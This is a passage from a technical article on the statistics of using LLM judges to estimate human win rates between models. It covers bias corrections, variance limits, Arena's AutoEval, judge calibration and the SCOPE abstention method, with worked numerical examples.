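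The comparison changes if people prefer A at a different rate on the labelled prompts than on the rest. Lee and colleagues simulated this case with a judge whose error rates stayed fixed. Suppose *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.7. On labelled prompts where people prefer A 75% of the time, the judge also picks A 75% of the time, so the gap is zero. On new prompts where people prefer A 50% of the time, the judge picks A 60% of the time. The difference estimator leaves the win rate at 60%, while the error-rate correction gives the correct 50%.

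That advantage depends on constant error rates, but a decisive judge's error rates usually change from one pair of models to another. The gap changes too. With α = 3, the judge overstates a human win rate of 60% by 8 points and one of 80% by 14, and it understates one of 40% by 8. Neither method works well for applying what an evaluator learned about one pair to another. The Beta curve and the log-odds line work better because they let the gap change with the win rate.

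### Why verdicts can rarely replace half the votes

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many human votes a judge can save. They ask by what factor the verdicts multiply the value of the votes. With unlimited verdicts and the tuned difference estimator, the factor is

1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between votes and verdicts across prompts. In the example above, ρ² is about 0.10 and the factor is 1.11, so 100 votes and any number of verdicts are worth about 111 votes.

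With yes-or-no verdicts alone, no unbiased method has lower variance than the tuned difference estimator. Dorner and colleagues show this by describing the votes and verdicts with three unknown numbers, which correspond to *h*, *q*₀ and *q*₁, and then applying the Cramér–Rao bound. No unbiased estimate from a given amount of data can have a variance below this bound, and the tuned difference estimator's variance equals it.

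They then show that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the model under evaluation, as is often the case for new models. They check every combination of error rates at which ρ² could reach its maximum, and none gives a value above one half. Under this condition, the judge's verdicts can at most double the value of the votes. The factor approaches two only when the agreement rate and the model's score are both close to 100%. If both are 80%, it is at most 1.6.

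On a test with right answers, the condition roughly means that the judge is no better at the task than the model it evaluates. In a comparison of two models, the score is the human win rate. The limit therefore applies if people prefer A 80% of the time and the judge agrees with 75% of votes. It doesn't apply when the win rate is close to 50%, because even a mediocre agreement rate is higher than that.

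The formula with ρ² still applies to close calls, but the gain is no larger. For two evenly matched models and a judge that favours neither, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. At 68% agreement, the tuned difference estimator makes the human votes worth 1.15 times as many, and making them worth twice as many would take 85.4% agreement. In Lee and colleagues' calculation, the error-rate correction needs that same 85.4% just to start beating human votes alone when the models are evenly matched.

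Decisiveness does not raise ρ. Suppose people prefer A 80% of the time, and a judge picks A on a random 90% of prompts. The judge is decisive, puts the right model ahead and agrees with 74% of human votes. But its verdicts are unrelated to how people voted on each prompt, so ρ is zero and using them does not reduce the number of human votes needed.

In practice, AI judges have only modestly reduced the number of human votes needed. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which a judge could multiply the value of those votes. When GPT-4 judged six models on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two for every model. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped slightly. The limit is higher if judging is much easier than the task itself.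 A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could multiply the value of the votes by up to four.

The limit applies to unbiased estimates of the win rate. An evaluator who only wants to know which of the two models wins more often can still do well with a few verdicts from a decisive judge, and one who accepts some bias can use information from outside the pair.

### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

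Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a little bias by restricting each of the judge's two error rates to a range. They estimate how often a single model fails, but the same algebra applies to win rates. Their method finds the win rate and the error rates within those ranges that together best fit all the votes and verdicts.

The ranges come from the labelled prompts. Suppose people preferred B on 20 labelled prompts and the judge agreed on 14 of them. If every value of *q*₀ was equally likely beforehand, there is now a 75% chance that *q*₀ lies between roughly 57% and 79%, and the method considers only values in that range. More human votes narrow the range. Restricting the values this way keeps an estimate based on few votes from reaching implausible error rates, but it biases the estimate whenever the true rate lies outside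 the range.

Shen and colleagues found that this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Grouping prompts by the judge's confidence and fitting separate error rates to each group reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few labels. Even a 30% reduction improves accuracy only about as much as collecting 40% more votes, so these methods don't remove the need for votes on the pair.

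### Rankings that give each judge its own sensitivity

An evaluator with several judges can correct for differences among them while ranking the models. Xu and colleagues give each judge a single sensitivity, which keeps a decisive judge's lopsided verdicts from exaggerating the gaps between models. Yu and colleagues' May 2026 model adds a second term for each judge's particular preferences, and they give an example showing why sensitivity alone isn't enough.

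In the example, three judges compare two answers to a coding problem. Answer A is correct but terse, and answer B is polished but has a fatal bug. A judge with coding expertise prefers A 62% of the time, while two general-purpose judges each prefer it only 15% of the time. Pooling the three gives A a win rate of 31%, and collecting more comparisons would increase the statistical confidence that B is better. All three judges are equally sensitive, so adjusting for sensitivity doesn't change the result. The second term lets the model represent the expert's opposite preference as a real disagreement.

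The method's main ranking averages the scores of all the judges in the panel without identifying which judge is right, and in the example that average still puts B first. To correct the judges towards human preferences, an evaluator could add human voters to the panel and use the ranking fitted to their votes instead of the panel's average. Yu and colleagues found that their model predicted unseen verdicts better than simpler models did on four real datasets, and that it handled near-ties better. Those results measure agreement with the judges, so they don't show how much a human ranking would benefit.

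### AutoEval

Arena has enough human votes to train a judge on them instead of correcting one afterwards. Its AutoEval system went live on July 30, 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). The system gives a new model a provisional rating within hours, before many people have voted on it. The site labels these ratings "AutoEval" and updates them as human votes arrive.

AutoEval uses a reward model that Arena trained on millions of votes. To rate a new model, AutoEval takes real prompts and answers from Arena's site and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability that a person would prefer the new model's answer. AutoEval counts this probability as a fractional vote, then combines these votes with the human votes on all the other models to calculate a rating in the usual way.

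Fractional votes keep the uncertainty that a count of wins loses. This should prevent much of the exaggeration seen in ordinary judges, provided the probabilities match how people vote.

Arena tested AutoEval by training the reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and then rating models released later. AutoEval's ratings had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the ratings from human votes, and most fell within the human ratings' confidence intervals. The second result matters because a decisive judge could rank the models just as well while spreading their ratings too far apart.

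In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model in a pair over 90% of the time when the gap was more than 10 rating points, and every time when the gap was more than 15. On the usual scale, those gaps correspond to human win rates of only 51.4% and 52.2%. When the gap was below five points, even the human votes weren't enough to tell which model was better.

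The reward model also predicted individual votes 8% to 10% more accurately than Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 did as judges. Few other evaluators could copy the approach, since it takes millions of votes. They could use Arena's ratings, but those measure what Arena's visitors prefer on the prompts they write.

### When a correction goes stale

Arena has to keep retraining its reward model because people's expectations of an answer change and the differences between models become subtler as the models improve. A correction for an ordinary judge goes out of date in the same way. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tests that a trained judge might fail: answers from newer models, answers from older models, and questions unlike those in its training data.

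A change in the mix of prompts alone can reverse a corrected choice. Suppose a judge overstates people's preference for A by 12 points on customer-support prompts and by 2 points on programming prompts. When 80% of the prompts are about support and the rest are about programming, the average gap is 10 points. A year later, only 40% are about support, so the gap is 6 points. If the judge now prefers A 58% of the time, subtracting the old 10-point gap gives 48% and the company picks B, even though people prefer A 52% of the time.

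An evaluator who recorded the gap for each type of prompt can fix this by recalculating the average with the new mix. A new candidate model is harder to deal with because its style may be one that the judge favors more than people do, and votes on older models won't reveal that unless those votes covered similar answers. Changing the judge model or its instructions also requires new votes, since either can change both the judge's decisiveness and its bias.

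Fresh votes can show whether an old correction still works, but a small sample will catch only large changes. With the agreement rate in the earlier example, the gap measured from 100 votes has a standard error of 5.6 points. A four-point change reversed the company's choice, and reducing the 95% margin of error to that size would take about 750 votes. That many votes alone would give the human win rate with a standard error of less than two points.

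## Confidence in single verdicts and when a judge should abstain

If people voted on every prompt, the company wouldn't need a judge. It might instead accept the judge's verdict where it is probably right and have the judge abstain, or give no verdict, on the other prompts. That requires a probability for each verdict, and there are several ways to get one:

- Read the token probabilities. If the judge gives "A" a probability of 57% and "B" 3%, rescaling the two so that they add up to 100% gives A 95%.
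- Ask the judge for a number, such as the probability that A's answer is better.
- Run the comparison several times with some randomness in the output. If the judge picks A in eight runs out of ten, its confidence in A is 80%.
- Swap the order of the answers and see whether the verdict changes.
- Ask several judges and count how many agree.

### Good calibration is not enough

For abstention to work, a judge's confidence needs resolution as well as calibration. Resolution means that right verdicts tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of resolution is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones no better than chance.

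*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared several kinds of confidence on 2,000 Chatbot Arena votes that picked a winner. The table shows the results with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, one order | 0.138 | 0.735 |
| Number the judge gives on request | 0.073 | 0.472 |
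| Whether both orders give the same verdict | 0.129 | 0.720 |
| Token probability averaged over both orders | 0.112 | 0.736 |

The requested confidence numbers had the smallest calibration error but were useless for deciding when to abstain. Their AUROC was also below 0.5 for the three other judges, all from the Qwen2.5 family.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the March 2026 study of 490 pairs mentioned earlier, found a mean calibration error of 0.12 when the judge was asked to state a probability, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. The study grouped the pairs by the probability the judge gave that A was better, then checked how often A was better according to quality scores stored with the dataset.

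| Probability given to A | Requested: average | Requested: A was better | Token: average | Token: A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

When token probabilities averaged 98% for A, A was better only 61% of the time. According to the study, a judge told to output just "A" or "B" has already committed to a bare verdict, so the probability reflects how firmly the judge will choose an answer, not how likely that answer is to be right. The figures of 0.12 and 0.27 weight all five rows equally, but most token probabilities fell in the top and bottom rows, where the gaps were 29 and 37 points. The error on a typical pair was therefore probably larger than 0.27.

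The probabilities the judge gave when asked were also unreliable. Answers it rated 69% likely to be better were better only 46% of the time, less often than answers it rated 43% likely to be better.

These results are consistent with the low AUROC for requested numbers. A judge that always gives its preferred answer 80%, and is right 80% of the time, would match the observed frequencies perfectly in a table like this one, but its AUROC would be 0.5. The requests also differed, since the March study asked for the probability that A was better, while Badshah and colleagues asked smaller, older models to add a score from "total guess" to "absolute certainty" to their verdicts. An evaluator who plans to use requested numbers should check both their calibration and their AUROC on some labelled pairs.

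### Asking the same judge again

A judge can look more certain when its confidence is measured from repeated runs than when it is asked to give a number. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, from August 2025, tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong. The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, for four of the judges.

| Judge | Requested number | Ten runs | Token probability |
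|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 57 | 67 | 66 |

GPT-4o was right on only half of the pairs. At that accuracy, a calibration error of 47 points means its ten runs usually agreed, whether or not they were right.

Repetition averages out randomness in the judge's output but leaves any consistent bias in place. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges in commercial use that gave almost perfectly repeatable results (test–retest reliability above 0.95) but had a severe bias towards answers in a particular position. Han and Kim ran about 500 comparisons three times each. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned the same result all three times for every comparison, partly because it ran with randomness turned off. Measuring confidence by agreement between runs would have given each of those results 100%,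 even though Flash-Lite often disagreed with voters.

Running a judge repeatedly can still improve its verdict. When Badshah and colleagues took the majority of five runs, accuracy was 7 to 10 points higher than with their two-order method. But in five of six tests, the share of runs that agreed was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

### Asking other judges

Judges from different companies should share fewer biases than repeated runs of one judge. The simplest way to combine their verdicts is a majority vote, which was right on 80.0% of the JudgeBench pairs in the August 2025 study, with a calibration error of 10.8 points.

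The study's own method, LLM-as-a-Fuser, also uses the judges' reasons. One model, the fuser, reads the prompt, both answers, and each judge's choice, confidence and explanation, then makes its own choice and states its confidence. With Qwen3-235B-A22B as the fuser, accuracy was 86.3% and the calibration error was 6.4 points, compared with 77.4% and 11.8 points when the same model judged alone.

The benefit depends heavily on which model acts as the fuser. Qwen3 departed from the majority on 46 pairs and was right on 34 of them. GPT-4o departed from it on 118 pairs and was right on only six, which brought its accuracy down to 49.7%, the same as when it judged alone. DeepSeek-R1 did worse as a fuser than alone, at 68.6% against 76.9%. Every JudgeBench pair has a correct answer, so these results don't show that a fuser's confidence would match the share of people who prefer an answer.

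Agreement among judges is less reliable for predicting a human vote. In the September 2026 Arena analysis described earlier, when all twelve judges agreed, voters sided with them only 60.6% of the time, so treating unanimity as near certainty would have been badly overconfident.

The usual reply is that a single voter is a noisy reference. Let *v* be the chance that a voter sides with the majority of people, and *c* the chance that the unanimous judges do. If the two are independent, the judges match the voter with probability

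*cv* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *v*).

Setting this equal to 60.6% shows how much our estimate of the judges' accuracy depends on *v*. If voters side with the majority only 60.6% of the time, the unanimous judges could always be right about the majority view. If *v* is 70%, the judges are right about it 77% of the time, and if *v* is 80%, 68% of the time. With only one vote per comparison, we can't tell which value of *v* is correct.

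Shared preferences probably explain part of the disagreement. Arena (2026) reports in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* that judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do, and the analysis included some comparisons in which a judge had written one of the answers. One judge's preference for its own answer can't make all twelve agree. But according to Han and Kim, the analysis also found that most judges favour models from their own family, so several of the twelve may favour the same answer for that reason.

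### How SCOPE decides when to abstain

Swapping the order of the answers exposes a bias that repeating the comparison in the same order does not reveal. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small models choose which of two passages better answered a search query. The models' choices changed with the order on 24% to 45% of pairs. In about three quarters of those cases, the judge looked certain both times, with a token probability above 95% in each order. When the choice stayed the same, it was right 85% to 93% of the time.

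SCOPE, the method that Badshah and colleagues introduced in February 2026, builds on this. It has three steps.

SCOPE first has the judge compare the answers in both orders, then averages its two probabilities that A is better. If the judge gives A 95% when A comes first and 85% when it comes second, the average is 90%. If it gives A 98% and then 10%, the average is 54%, so a verdict that was nearly certain in one order becomes close to even.

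SCOPE then converts the average, *p*, into an uncertainty score:

*s* = −[*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)].

The score is highest, at 0.693, when *p* is 50%. An average of 54% scores 0.690 and one of 90% scores 0.325. The score depends only on how far *p* is from 50%, so the formula adds no information.

Finally, SCOPE uses labelled pairs to choose the highest score at which it will still accept a verdict. The evaluator sets a target error rate α, such as 10%. A cut-off is allowed if the number of errors among the *k* labelled pairs it accepts is at most

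α*k* − 1.

With a 10% target, 100 accepted pairs may include up to nine errors, and 500 may include up to 49. Each limit is one less than 10% of the accepted pairs, to allow for the next verdict being wrong. SCOPE uses the loosest cut-off that meets this condition, and if none does, the judge abstains on every pair.

Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE on three datasets of human preferences. They used half of each dataset to choose the cut-off and the other half to check it, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and dataset. The table shows the results on Chatbot Arena votes.

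| Judge | Error if it never abstains | Error among accepted verdicts | Share of verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.9% | 9.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.1% | 9.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.9% | 9.9% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.8% | 9.9% | 58.3% |

A stricter target means that fewer verdicts are accepted. On MT-Bench, the share of Llama's verdicts that were accepted fell from 54.3% to 7.2% when the target went from 10% to 5%.

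SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a simpler method that picks the cut-off where the error on labelled pairs is just within the target. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, where the share of accepted verdicts rose from 10.2% to 24.6%. The improvement must come from the uncertainty score, since SCOPE's rule for choosing a cut-off is stricter. The simpler method used token probabilities from only one order of the two answers.

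### What the error target covers

Badshah and colleagues prove that the error rate among accepted verdicts on new pairs will not exceed the target, however poor the judge is. The proof assumes that the labelled and new pairs are exchangeable, which roughly means that shuffling them together would change nothing statistically. That assumption often fails when the labelled pairs come from older models than the ones being compared.

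The proof has a gap because it treats labelled and new pairs as interchangeable even after the labelled ones have determined the cut-off. If a judge guesses at random and its confidence is meaningless, its ten most confident verdicts will still all be right by luck in at least one labelled set in 1,024. SCOPE would then accept some of its verdicts on new pairs, and half of those would be wrong. This is rare, and the method worked well in tests with an informative score and 1,000 labelled pairs. But an evaluator with few labels should check the accepted verdicts against fresh votes before relying on the target.

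Even when the labelled and new pairs are exchangeable, the 10% is an average over all the pairs in the pool. The error rate could be 5% for most pairs of candidate models and 30% for the two the company is comparing. As with any agreement rate, a low error rate doesn't rule out judge bias. SCOPE also needs the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

### How abstention changes a win rate

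When each label is a single vote, an error means only that the judge disagreed with one voter. To keep errors below 10%, SCOPE has to find prompts on which voters agree with the judge more than 90% of the time. People's preferences are unusually lopsided on such prompts, so a win rate calculated from those prompts alone will usually misstate the overall preference.

Suppose 52% of people prefer A on each of 60 prompts, and 80% prefer A on each of another 40, so A's human win rate is 63.2%. Suppose also that the judge's probabilities equal these shares exactly and that the evaluator averages them. The average over all 100 prompts is the correct 63.2%, but if the judge abstains on the 60 doubtful prompts, the average rises to 80%.

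Abstaining has raised the judge's accuracy, measured by how often its choices match a random voter's, from 63.2% to 80%. But it has also increased A's lead over 50% from 13.2 points to 30, even though every probability the judge gave was right. A team that looked only at accuracy would approve the change and then overpay for A.

Abstention can also reverse the choice. If 65% of people prefer A on each of 80 prompts and 10% prefer it on each of another 20, A's human win rate is 54%. A judge that abstains unless its confidence is at least 80% keeps only the 20 prompts, where A's win rate is 10%, so the company picks B.

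### What to do with the skipped prompts

An evaluator can count the skipped prompts as ties, giving each model half a win, or have people judge them. The table shows both remedies for the first example, where the correct answer is 63.2%. In the right-hand column, the evaluator counts each accepted verdict as a full win instead of averaging the judge's probabilities. The judge picks A on all 40 accepted prompts.

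| Treatment of the 60 skipped prompts | Averaging the judge's probabilities | Counting the judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80% | 100% |
| Count them as ties | 62% | 70% |
| Send them to people | 63.2% on average | 71.2% on average |

Counting the skipped prompts as ties works well here because people were almost evenly split on them. The error this adds is the share of prompts skipped (60%) times the gap between their human win rate and 50% (two points), or 1.2 points. If people had preferred A on 60% of those prompts, the estimate would have been six points too low. In the example where abstention reversed the choice, counting skipped prompts as ties raises A's win rate from 10% to 42%, which still puts B ahead.

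Sending the skipped prompts to people removes this error. In the reversed example, it gives A the correct 54% on average. It doesn't correct the verdicts that the evaluator accepted, so the right-hand column is still eight points too high. People also need to vote on a random sample of the accepted prompts so that the evaluator can measure the judge's average gap on them.

One vote on each of the 60 skipped prompts adds a standard error of 3.9 points to the estimate. Votes on a random 20 of them would add 6.7 points, and the evaluator would still have to give the skipped group 60% of the weight. Pooling the 20 votes with the 40 accepted prompts would give A about 71%, because the skipped prompts would count for only a third of the total.

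Checking a prompt against human votes is most useful when the judge is likely to be wrong and the mistake would do a lot of harm. These aren't necessarily the prompts where the judge is least certain. A judge's scores may be close because the two answers are almost equally good, and then a wrong choice does little harm. The March 2026 study tried using the gap between a judge's scores to decide which prompts to check against reference labels. The gap explained only 2.5% of the variation in the judge's squared errors, and choosing prompts at random worked about as well.

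Even if the judge's probabilities were perfect, each doubtful prompt should get only slightly more votes than the others when the aim is to estimate a win rate. The most efficient split of a fixed number of votes between two groups of prompts is proportional to each group's size times the standard deviation of its votes. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.50 on the doubtful prompts and 0.40 on the others, so each doubtful prompt should get about 25% more votes.
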